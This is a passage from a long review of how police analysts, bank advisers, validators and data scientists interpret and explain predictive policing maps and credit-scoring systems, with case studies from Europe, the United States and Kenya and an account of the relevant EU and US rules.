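Danish analysts are brokers with little power. They can recommend a patrol but cannot order one, and the dispatch centre drops their suggestions when emergency calls come in. They use maps to persuade patrol officers. The head of a dispatch centre said that people understand at once why they should go somewhere if "the area is completely red". Such a map leaves out most of what the analyst knows about the weaknesses of the data. But the official handbook tells analysts to distinguish fact from their own opinion,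 which the Dutch officers' slides did not do.

Karlsson is openly critical of the police, but much of the evidence for the gap between promise and use comes from the police's own reports. The thesis does not measure how accurate the analysts' forecasts were.

### Why did the Dutch officers go further?

| Place and period | Who interprets the prediction? | Can they see the reasons? | Do users know what has changed? |
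|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Switzerland, to about 2020 | An operator | Yes, the burglary behind each alert | Planners in part, patrol officers hardly |
| Philadelphia, 2015–16 | Nobody | Patrol officers cannot | There are no changes to know about |
| Four British police organisations, 2017 and 2019 | No distinct broker | Officers know the kind of data, not the calculation | Officers know when they ignore a hotspot |
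| Mid-sized English force, 2018 | The officers who use the scores | Yes, the components and case files | Yes, they make the changes themselves |
| Denmark, mostly 2021–22 | An intelligence analyst | Yes for their own forecasts, but not how the platform structures data | Only if the analyst tells them |

None of these studies describes brokers who secretly replaced most of a system's predictions, as the Dutch officers did. People in the German, Swiss and English forces could look up the crimes behind an alert or score, and they disputed individual predictions but kept using the system. Many officers in Philadelphia, who could not look up those crimes, dismissed the predictions altogether. This fits the view that the Dutch officers stopped relying on CAS because it was opaque.

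The British interviews fit this explanation less well, since those officers distrusted the software partly because they understood it. The cases also differ in whether staff had to justify ignoring the software. In one of the departments that used PRECOBS, operators had to explain every rejection to a colleague, and the English officers had to justify ignoring a high score at a meeting. Such a duty makes it much harder to drop a system unnoticed, whether or not the system is opaque. The five studies cover different crimes and software and use different methods, so they cannot separate the two explanations, but a police force can easily give staff the reasons for a prediction and also require them to justify rejecting it.

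### What EU law bans, and what the police are buying now

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if they do so solely from profiling or from an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means the automated evaluation of someone's personal data. The ban leaves three uses lawful:

- predictions about places, such as the maps from CAS and PRECOBS;
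- systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity;
- risk assessments of people that do not rely solely on profiling, which the Act classes as high-risk and subjects to duties such as human oversight.

The word "solely" in the ban gives brokers a legal importance they did not have before. A score that a computer calculates from personal data may be unlawful by itself but lawful if an officer adds relevant facts to the assessment. An officer who merely approves the score seems to add nothing. The ban also applies only to AI systems, so it would probably not cover a Dutch intelligence officer who searched the databases and put a suspect's name next to a red square by hand.

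The United States, Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU. Denmark is a member, but this ban does not bind its police because the country has opted out of EU justice policy.

Police forces have stopped using many of the older prediction tools for other reasons. Marciniak notes that by 2022 Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and Durham in England had given up well-known systems for rating individuals, amid concerns about civil rights, poor results and the effort of maintaining them. London's Gangs Violence Matrix was the only one on his list still in use, and the Metropolitan Police dropped it in 2024. The German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using PRECOBS in 2019, and the Dutch police have since given up CAS.

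Governments are still interested in prediction. In August 2025 the British government announced a crime map for England and Wales, meant to show where crime is likely to happen. It set aside an initial £4 million, asked for prototypes by April 2026 and wants the map to be fully working by 2030. In November 2025, Baden-Württemberg's parliament changed the law so that the state's police could use Palantir's software, which searches and links databases as POL-INTEL does. Analysts may do much of the forecasting on such a platform, as they did in Denmark.

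## Bank advisers and risk analysts between a credit score and a customer

A bank adviser often sits across the desk from the person whose reliability a computer has just estimated, whereas the residents of a red square on a predictive policing map never meet the intelligence officer who interprets it. The customer is not an end user in the usual sense, because the bank acts on the prediction. But a customer who has just been refused a loan wants to know why, and the adviser has to give some answer.

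### One application in a German bank

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about a million euros. Most of the team works at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff of the credit agency Schufa and of the financial supervisor. The resulting account combines several institutions, so no single bank need work exactly like this:

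1. The customer applies online or at a branch, where an adviser can help with the form.
2. The bank obtains a credit score from an outside agency, usually Schufa. The score reflects such things as missed payments, the number of credit cards and current loans.
3. The bank's own program combines this score with the customer's income, spending and account history, and applies rules that the bank's management has set.
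4. The program shows a coloured light. Green means that the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means that the adviser should refuse it. Yellow means that the program has no clear recommendation, and the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst.

Advisers can see the credit score and the customer's data. According to HIIG's project summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), they have no authority over clear cases and decide only when a customer needs an individual solution. Risk analysts know more about finance, consider additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the program. But only the advisers deal with customers in person, so they have to explain outcomes that the program or an analyst decided.

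The yellow light lets the analyst do openly what the Dutch intelligence officers did in secret. Everyone involved knows that the program had no answer and that a person supplied one. Züger and colleagues recommend this arrangement for other fields, and it is a good one, within limits.

However, a program can be wrong about a case without marking it as uncertain. One adviser told the researchers about a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment was easily enough to live on until then. A payment of €40,000, for example, would give him €4,000 a month. But he had no current income, which the adviser thought would always lead the program to refuse him. Such a case gets a red light, not a yellow one, so no analyst sees it unless the adviser steps in.

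Parents on parental leave have a similar problem, because their income has temporarily dropped. One adviser recalled that he had not thought the bank could give such a couple a mortgage until a colleague found the case understandable and told him to process it manually. This was good for the parents, but it depended on which colleague the adviser happened to ask. If a couple applied online, there might be nobody to notice the problem, and another banking expert complained that online forms have no free text field for describing it.

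Discretion can also hurt customers. An adviser to business customers described colleagues who turned down a sound applicant because a borrower in the same industry had once defaulted, though one default is very little evidence about the next borrower. A financial researcher heard a bank representative say at a conference that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling about it. Züger and colleagues point out that employees will probably be more cautious if their promotion depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on how much they lend.

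The room for judgement depends on the kind of loan. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, reports that some banks process instalment loans fully automatically, in most cases with no employee involved unless the customer is new. It found no fully automated lending in building finance, where employees still check the data and the value of the property. There might have been no colleague to ask if the parents on leave had wanted a car loan instead of a mortgage.

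### Fixed rules that staff took for AI

The bank programs in this study followed rules that managers chose and IT staff programmed, and did not learn from data. Some employees who worked closely with the programs, including the adviser who described the severance case, called them AI, but managers explained that they were not. HIIG adds that some employees were unsure whether the programs they used were AI, and that no person or institution had a complete overview of the process.

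People can understand such rules. If a bank refuses everyone whose loan payments would exceed 40 percent of their income, it can give every adviser that rule in writing. The program was opaque because the organisation had not told its employees how it worked, and disclosure and training would remove most of that opacity. The outside score is harder to explain because it reaches the bank as a finished number, and HIIG also criticises the credit agencies for their lack of transparency.

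Advisers may misinterpret a refusal if they don't know how the program works. If they believe it has learned from millions of loans, they may assume there is some hidden reason for refusing the man with the severance payment. Advisers who know that the program follows fixed rules can see that the rules make no allowance for his money.

Züger and colleagues suggest that banks appoint someone to oversee the whole process and keep explaining it to the people involved. This is close to the job of an algorithmic broker. In the theory, brokers are needed because algorithms that learn from data are hard to understand, but a bank can apparently also need one for a list of rules that its own managers wrote.

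### Loan consultants who lost the decision

At one large German banking group, advisers on small loans lost the option of referring doubtful cases to somebody else. *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) reports on interviews held in 2019 with 39 of the group's loan advisers, 14 of its managers and 11 people at its software supplier. An earlier program had only given recommendations, which advisers were free to ignore. In 2017 the group introduced a version, which the paper calls CleverLoan, that decides on loans of up to $100,000 and sets the terms. The adviser enters the customer's data, clicks a button and tells the customer the result.

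The researchers illustrate the change with a customer called Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and a consultant called Sarah, who has known him for years. In the past, Sarah would have approved the loan even though Tim sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank. CleverLoan rejects it within minutes because of his existing debt. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate, but Sarah cannot accept.

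Sarah's decision may not have been the better one. Tim's debts are a reason for caution, and the bank blamed its high default rate on consultants who judged customers inconsistently. The bank credited CleverLoan with reducing defaults, but the researchers give no figures. They also did not set out to measure whether the consultants' judgement had made lending better or worse.

Many experienced loan consultants saw themselves as data entry assistants now that the system made the decisions. One had chosen the profession because it felt "something like being the mayor in a city council". Service desk employees, who used to greet customers and fill out transfer forms, viewed the change more favourably. After a short training course they could work as loan consultants themselves, and one of them said that "you can't actually make mistakes" when the system takes the decision. They could move up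 because the job no longer required any judgement about loans, whereas the Dutch intelligence officers had risen by learning to give better advice.

The consultants did not know CleverLoan's rules either. European law required the algorithm to be comprehensible, but it was comprehensible only to a few people at the supplier, who did not share the rules with the bank. One rule dates from the years after 2015, when many refugees came to Germany. Repayment data indicated that recent arrivals defaulted more often, so CleverLoan began to refuse anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. Consultants could easily have explained this rule, but nobody had told them about it.

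The same example suggests that CleverLoan may be more like the fixed rules in the HIIG study than the word "AI" implies. The program found the pattern in the data, but the supplier's management board had to approve the new criterion before it took effect. The board could therefore have told the bank exactly what had changed and why.

### Invented reasons

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) followed loan consultants at a large German bank from January 2019 to January 2025. It draws on conversations with 55 consultants and 15 customers and on about 31 days of observation. The banking group is almost certainly the same as in the earlier study, since Mayer worked on both and the number of employees and the year of the new program match. The two studies should therefore count as one case, but the later one shows what happened there afterwards.

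When the program refuses a loan, it lists the reasons in a page of bullet points. Strich and colleagues describe Sarah following the program's guidance when she explains the refusal to Tim. Mayer and colleagues found that consultants often kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave reasons of their own instead.

Sometimes they did this because the official reason made no sense to them. One consultant could not understand why a customer with an above-average income and no debts had an "unstable financial situation". Consultants also feared for their jobs, because a customer who saw how little they contributed might apply online next time. One found it convenient to blame inflation or the currency market for a new income threshold, reasoning that the customer would have no way to know.

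Unlike the Dutch officers, the loan consultants could not replace the computer's decision, so they gave customers their own explanations for it. A guessed explanation can do more harm than saying "I don't know", because the customer may act on it. In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that his credit history was the problem. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he didn't know about. If the consultant had guessed wrong, the customer might spend weeks trying to correct a record with no mistake in it, while the real obstacle remained.

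Customers rarely argued, because they assumed the consultant knew best. Some planned to try another bank. Most dealt with a consultant only once, or a few times over several years, so the consultants seldom found out that their explanations had failed. By the researchers' last visit in 2025, the bank's management had begun to worry that customers would see no point in a bank with branches and personal advice.

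### American bank employees who answer for the system

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, describe American bank employees in much the same position. They interviewed 16 workers who regularly used systems that make or support decisions. Six were doctors, five worked in finance, and the other five had jobs in which software drew up schedules, allocated resources or recommended whom to hire. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who made the decision in each case, who could contest it and who had to explain it. (The study appeared in November 2026, but the interviews date from 2024 or earlier, because the researchers had already published another part of the same sessions by then.)

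The five finance workers, two of them branch managers, all used automated underwriting, in which a program approves or refuses a loan. Only they had to explain decisions they did not make. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". The doctors still made the final decisions, and the workers in the third group received instructions or recommendations that they were expected to follow.

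A loan officer remembered two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All the officer could say was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Both branch managers had seen customers go bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. In their experience, the system gave such bankruptcies too much weight, and they had hardly any way to add the circumstances.

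Five people are too few to show how common this is in American banking. Each kind of system also occurred mainly in one industry, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the system from those of working in a bank. The interviews also don't show that machine learning caused the problem, because the researchers' definition of AI included programs with fixed rules. But the German consultants' similar experience makes the finding more credible. In both countries, employees had to defend a refusal without knowing enough about the reasons for it.

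The American employees mainly wanted to know what the customer could change. In a design exercise, they drew up explanations for the customer that included counterfactuals, statements of what would have led to a different result. Counterfactuals differ somewhat from what Wendy asked for, which was the top three variables behind a red square. The most important reason for a refusal may be a bankruptcy six years ago, which the customer can't change, but a smaller loan or a longer repayment period might be enough for an approval.

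### Coaching the applicant

Advisers who cannot change the rules can still influence the result through the information they and the customer enter. "Which levers do I need to pull?" asked one banker who had to explain other people's refusals.

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose loan payments would exceed 40 percent of their income. A customer earns €2,500 a month, already pays €400 a month for a car, and wants to borrow €24,000. The table shows three versions of the application, leaving out interest.

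| Application | Monthly payments | Income entered | Share of income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment over 36 months | €1,067 | €2,500 | 43% | Refused |
| Repayment over 60 months | €800 | €2,500 | 32% | Approved |
| Repayment over 36 months, with €300 of occasional overtime entered as salary | €1,067 | €2,800 | 38% | Approved |

An adviser who suggests the longer repayment period gives useful advice, because the monthly payments are lower, though the customer will pay interest for longer. Entering the overtime as salary changes only the program's input, and the customer is no better able to pay than before.

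Most coaching is probably more innocent than this. Züger and colleagues regard help with the form as a central part of the adviser's job, because experts often named input errors as a reason applications fail. But when the form has no suitable field, it can be hard to tell help from manipulation. For example, an adviser could enter the severance payment as ten months of salary, which describes the man's finances fairly but is not literally true. Processing the case manually, as the adviser did for the parents on leave, is better because the bank can then see the exception and perhaps add the missing field.

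Coaching can also affect later decisions if the program learns from past loans. If many advisers enter overtime as salary, the records will contain borrowers who appear to earn €2,800 but repay like people who earn €2,500. The next version of the model will give less weight to a salary of €2,800, so customers who really earn that much will get lower scores. The data scientists would see only that salary had become a weaker predictor, unless an adviser told them why.

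Customers who apply online have no adviser to coach them. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants as the only humans dealing with the system, responsible for entering data whose significance they do not understand. European law gives applicants a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but the explanation comes too late to help them fill in the form.

### Explaining to customers and explaining to colleagues

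Mayer and colleagues compared the loan consultants with two groups who had to explain a computer's decisions to their coworkers. Neither group could easily overrule the computer, but both found better ways to explain its decisions than the consultants did.

The seed sorters worked for a company that develops new plant varieties. They judged seeds by eye and hand until the company introduced machines that photograph and sort each seed. The sorters still had to tell the supply chain managers why a machine had rejected part of a batch. At first they made up familiar reasons, much as the loan consultants did, and often blamed the colour. The managers complained that these reasons did not help them decide which country to send the seed to. So the sorters studied the machines' images and learned, for example, that uneven levels of chlorophyll can mean the seeds will germinate unevenly. They began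 going through the images with the managers every week, and the managers came to rely on them when a buyer complained.

The recruiters worked for a large consumer goods company, where a program selected job candidates based on their personality scores. The senior managers who interviewed the candidates had never thought highly of the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters were happy to show them the scores. Then a manager asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a new report, which compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions. The managers liked the report and used it.

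Mayer and colleagues judge these explanations mainly by whether the audience accepted the decisions. This is a sensible measure of the brokers' authority, but a bad prediction can come with a convincing explanation. One senior manager wanted to hire a candidate despite doubts about her motivation, partly because she had the highest score. The new report made such scores more persuasive, but the researchers did not test whether the scores became better at predicting job performance.

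Brokers who face colleagues do seem to have an advantage, but the cases also differ in other ways:

| Broker | Audience | Usual contact | Can the broker change the result? | What the broker came to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loan consultants | Customers | Once, or every few years | No | Hide the program's reasons and give others |
| Seed sorters | Supply chain managers | Every week | No | Study the images and explain them |
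| Recruiters | Senior managers | Regular | Not easily | Have the developers redesign the report |
| Dutch intelligence officers | Police managers | Regular | Yes | Replace the predictions |
| French bank advisers | Customers | Often over many years | Yes, the product on offer | Follow the list of names but choose the product themselves |

The French advisers show that a broker who deals with customers can do more than defend the computer's recommendations. In 2018 and 2019, researchers interviewed 27 employees of a French bank where a learning algorithm listed customers to call and products to offer them. The advisers usually called the people on the list, but then asked about their plans and often suggested something else. Some also recorded meetings from previous weeks as new appointments to meet their weekly target. The bank initially expected advisers to follow the recommendations strictly,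 but relaxed this rule after about two years, when managers realised that the predictions were sometimes poor.

Carreri, Gosetti and Masiero (2023), in *Digitalization of relational space in the service triangle*, found something similar among 16 front-line employees of a large Italian bank. They resented the lists, and one said they felt like "caged chickens" who had to sell whatever the bank told them to. But they could also use a prediction as an excuse to phone a customer. One employee gave the example of calling about accident insurance and learning that the customer's car insurance is about to expire.

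Both studies are several years old and concern suggestions about what to sell. A customer can decline accident insurance, so the adviser does not have to justify suggesting it. There is much less to discuss when a loan is refused. The loan consultants' difficulty therefore probably came more from having to announce a final decision to someone they would hardly ever see again than from customer contact itself.

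Regular contact does not guarantee honest explanations either. The Dutch police managers met the intelligence officers regularly but never discovered that the advice no longer came from CAS. The seed sorters also had the advantage of hearing from buyers how good the seed was. One sorter admitted to disagreeing with the machine about some seeds that buyers later said were fine. Loan consultants get no such feedback about the customers whose loan refusals they have to defend, because the bank cannot observe whether those customers would have repaid.

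## Bank specialists who explain models to managers, auditors and regulators

A loan consultant who guesses why the computer refused a customer may face no consequences, but the bank must be able to give the real reason. American and European law both entitle applicants to it, and bank supervisors expect banks to understand the models they use for lending. The Dutch police had no such duty to people living in the squares that CAS marked red on its map, and did not tell them that their street had been marked or why.

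Banks therefore employ people who can explain a model. Data scientists work out the reasons for a score, project managers present them, and validators check models that other people built. The intelligence officers gave their explanations to Dutch police managers who looked at their phones. Algorithmic brokers in banks have a more demanding audience, because a bank examiner who does not understand an explanation can keep asking questions.

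### How a score becomes a reason

In the United States, the duty to explain credit refusals comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s and Regulation B, which sets out the details. A lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the main reasons or offer to supply them on request. The reasons must be specific, so it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's minimum score or to cite the bank's internal policy. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

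Lenders produce these notices with a program that picks the applicable reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "length of employment". The selection is easiest to see with a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. In this invented example, the applicant has 140 points and needs 200.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
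|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Share of card limit in use | 15 | 35 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 30 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Income | 50 | 42 | −8 | 45 | −5 |
| Total | 140 | 202 | 62 | 260 | 120 |

The commentary to Regulation B describes both comparisons in the table and allows either. If the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the three main reasons are, in order, missed payments, the share of her credit limit in use and a short credit history. If it compares her with all applicants, they are the share of her limit in use, missed payments and recent applications. Both lists are arithmetically correct, but the first implies that she should wait until her credit history is longer, and the second that she should stop applying for cards.

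She cannot learn from either list what would have been enough. If she paid down her cards and earned the average 60 points for that factor, she would still have only 185.

When a model is not a simple sum, lenders can calculate each variable's contribution with an attribution method such as SHAP, where the background sample serves as the comparison group. An employee then has to match the model's variables to the phrases on the notice. A model may use hundreds of variables, while the notice has room for a few short statements, so one phrase often has to cover many variables. The employee therefore decides in advance what thousands of applicants will be told, without seeing any of their cases.

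### Guidance that the regulator withdrew

Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for denying credit. The checklist dates from a time when lenders mostly looked at income, debts and payment history, and it does not fit a model that also uses data on where people shop.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the complexity of an algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. If they could not say why a model had refused someone, they could not lawfully use it for that decision. In a second circular a year later, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick a reason on the checklist that did not accurately describe the model's reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient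 projected income" would probably not be acceptable.

Both circulars appear on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list with the date 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), which also explains how lawyers can still use them in court. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants specific main reasons, but they no longer have the agency's guidance on what this means for complex models.

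(The position in 2026 is less clear. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new Circular 2026-03 with much the same message. Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput, who runs a fraud-prevention company, may have confused the two.)

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most important one for modellers removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking rule that harmed one group more than another. Banks must still explain individual refusals, but this regulation no longer gives them a reason to explain why a model refuses one group more often.

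### Validators, who are paid to doubt the model

A refusal notice explains one decision, but supervisors also want to know whether the model as a whole is fit to make decisions. Since 2011, they have told banks in their guidance to have someone other than the model's developers examine it. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced that guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old text.

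The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. Dutch intelligence officers had the independence but at first lacked the expertise, and when they found what looked like a fault in the burglary times, they did not have the standing to make the data scientists correct it.

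Validators judge whether a model's design makes sense, including the choice of data and the assumptions. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others instead. Validators also compare predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5 percent chance of default, about 50 of them should have defaulted, and a count of 120 means that something is wrong. Validators repeat these checks after the model goes into use, because customers and economic conditions change.

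Bank specialists have a harder time with models from outside suppliers, who may keep the code and data secret. The guidance still expects the bank to understand the design and check the results. A validator can check the results without the supplier's help, because the bank knows which borrowers repaid. But the bank cannot give an applicant the real reason for a refusal if the supplier has not disclosed it, as with the German consultants' CleverLoan program.

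The guidance also has gaps:

- It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- Its definition of a model leaves out software that merely follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The German lending programs whose own staff mistook them for AI might therefore fall outside it if an American bank used them.
- It does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

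More importantly, the new text sets no enforceable standards. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the OCC, the supervisor of national banks, announced it, states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Davis Polk calls the approach more principles-based. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. But a validator who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer argue that examiners will object if the bank ignores the guidance. The text also says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. That is broadly true, but it may make it easier to put validators under the manager whose model they are checking.

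Examiners have not lost interest. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that they had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave them a framework for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. (The title follows a recent executive order, and the term covers everything the agency used to call artificial intelligence.)

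The framework covers credit decisions among other uses. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend more on the consequences of a failure than on the technology's sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need closer supervision than an advanced one that drafts memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Banks' legal duties stay the same, but opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. A bank that lets a language model assess credit applications will still need someone who can state the main reasons for a decision.

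### What European applicants can demand

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person, and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear who had to provide this information when one company calculated a credit score and another refused the loan.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a loan applicant whom a bank had refused after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency Schufa. Schufa told the applicant roughly how its scoring worked but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the applicant's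 protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to. A bank adviser who receives only the finished score has the same difficulty explaining it.

How strongly a lender relies on a score is still open to argument under the ruling. A case may fall outside the rule if a risk analyst weighs the score against other evidence, but probably not if the analyst always follows the score.

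In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances too weak. The information the agency later disclosed suggested, if anything, good credit. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in an intelligible form, which personal data the agency had used and how. The agency could not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, but it might do so by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

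The Court in effect asked for both halves of brokerage. An agency that only publishes its formula has skipped "translating to", and an agency whose explanation does not fit the result has failed at "translating from".

The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, is more direct. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can demand human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. The man with the severance payment, whom a German adviser expected the program to refuse, would be entitled to have someone look at his case even without a sympathetic adviser.

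The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Lenders must assign oversight of these systems to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. These staff must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, unless other EU law already provides one. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, for credit scoring to December 2027 at the latest.

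The Act's definition of AI does not cover programs that only execute rules written by people, so many of the German lending programs are probably exempt. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive do cover such programs, because they apply to automated processing of any kind.

### The data scientist as translator

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people from banks, AI suppliers, consultancies and similar firms, mostly European, for 30 to 60 minutes each between April and November 2025. Hardly any of them had an official job explaining models. Data scientists and technical project managers did this in addition to building the models.

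One of them, identified as P6, had led a project at an Asian bank to find customers to offer credit cards. The model used unusual data, such as how often people logged in to the bank's app or withdrew cash. P6 showed the business team SHAP charts of what drove the scores, but "the business would not understand it" because they were used to regression coefficients. He therefore built what he called a "translation layer", sorting the variables by hand into those whose effect rose steadily, fell steadily, or followed a more complicated pattern.

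This gave the managers something they could compare with their own experience, and it exposed odd results. For example, customers who had a personal loan but no credit card scored worse, and the data scientists had to defend that result. The sorting also lost information. A manager who sees the label "complex" knows that a variable's effect is not a straight line, but not where it turns. According to P6, the project enlarged the bank's credit card base by 40 percent, but he does not report how many of the new customers repaid.

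Another participant, P11, certified AI systems for a supplier and adjusted explanations to the reader's place in the process. The customer at the end might hear "no, because your balance is too low", while a developer or auditor tracing the decision back needed more technical detail at each step. This is sensible if the short version accurately summarizes the long one. P10, who worked for a different supplier, used language models to make Shapley values easier to read. P16 insisted on constant manual checks because the generated text may have little to do with the input.

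Evite and colleagues also asked participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. They conclude that accuracy and compliance are preconditions, while ease of understanding determines whether people adopt a system. The ranks themselves mean little. One participant put compliance first because it was a given, and another put it last because the tool was already restricted to approved information. The researchers therefore did not analyze the rankings statistically and relied on the reasons participants gave.

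Some of those reasons reflect brokers' perception of the law, which is not always accurate. Two employees of the same bank said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority did not allow black-box models in decision-making. The Central Bank's 2025 guide to internal models sets conditions for machine learning but does not ban it. A bank whose specialists believe in a ban will choose simpler models, which may be easier to explain but may also be less accurate than models the rules would have permitted.

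### Nairobi: changing the model and the borrowers

The supervisor is more distant in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026). Mwesigwa spent nine months of 2025 among companies that build credit scores in Nairobi, following four startups and interviewing 30 people from startups, banks, telephone companies and public bodies. Many Kenyans have no credit bureau record, so the startups looked for other evidence. With the user's permission, their apps read the text messages that confirm every mobile money payment.

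A computer can collect such messages, but someone has to work out what they mean, and here that work began before there was a model to explain. The technical head of one startup, which the researchers call Moonshot, once spent four hours reading messages to learn how people earned their money and whether they saved or bet. A contractor labelling 50,000 messages for an American company added categories such as sports betting and food, which he knew from local experience would matter.

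Moonshot's first model relied mostly on how much money passed through a person's account, because the team assumed that people with high incomes would easily repay a loan of about $4. Only about 20 percent of borrowers repaid. The team concluded that people with plenty of cash did not care about small penalties and held loans from five or six lenders at once. The team stopped sorting applicants into good and bad, and began to give riskier people smaller loans that could grow over time.

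Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that lenders also adjust the setting to suit the model, as well as adjusting the model to its setting as in that case. When borrowers noticed that a busy account raised their limit, they moved money around to look busier, so one bank capped how much this could raise the limit. Moonshot flagged phones that several people had used to apply for loans. This catches fraud, but many poorer Kenyans share a phone with relatives or neighbours. A model built on the assumption of one phone per borrower marks them as suspicious, and they can avoid this only by living more like the people it was designed around.

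The planners of the Hustler Fund, a government loan scheme launched in 2022, wanted to reach people whom existing scores excluded, so they left out signals such as gambling and account turnover. An engineer at a telephone company put the repayment rate at "well below 40%", compared with around 60% for mobile loans generally. The weaker score may have contributed to the low repayment rate, but the government had also announced that it would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, so borrowers had less to lose by defaulting.

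At the banks, product and business managers interpreted the scores, using what they knew of local borrowing habits. They had trouble with the data scientists' favourite measure, the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if a score ranks borrowers no better than chance and 1 if everyone who repays scores higher than everyone who defaults. One product lead could not understand why scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 still produced default rates of 15 to 30 percent.

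Such a Gini does not imply defaults of only 3 to 6 percent, although Mwesigwa and colleagues agree that it should. The coefficient measures how well a score ranks people by risk, but the default rate also depends on who applies and the cut-off score the bank sets. If 30 of 100 applicants are going to default and the bank lends to all 100, 30 percent will default even with a perfect Gini of 1. The scorecards may also have done worse on new customers than in testing. A broker between the two groups could have asked which of these explained the defaults, and given the product lead the expected default rate at each possible cut-off instead of the Gini.

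### Does the law make explanations more faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually affected the model's output. A standard explanation, which uses the same few phrases for everyone, can also be faithful, since many people are refused credit because they missed payments. The danger is that a lender satisfies the law with a familiar phrase whether or not it is true.

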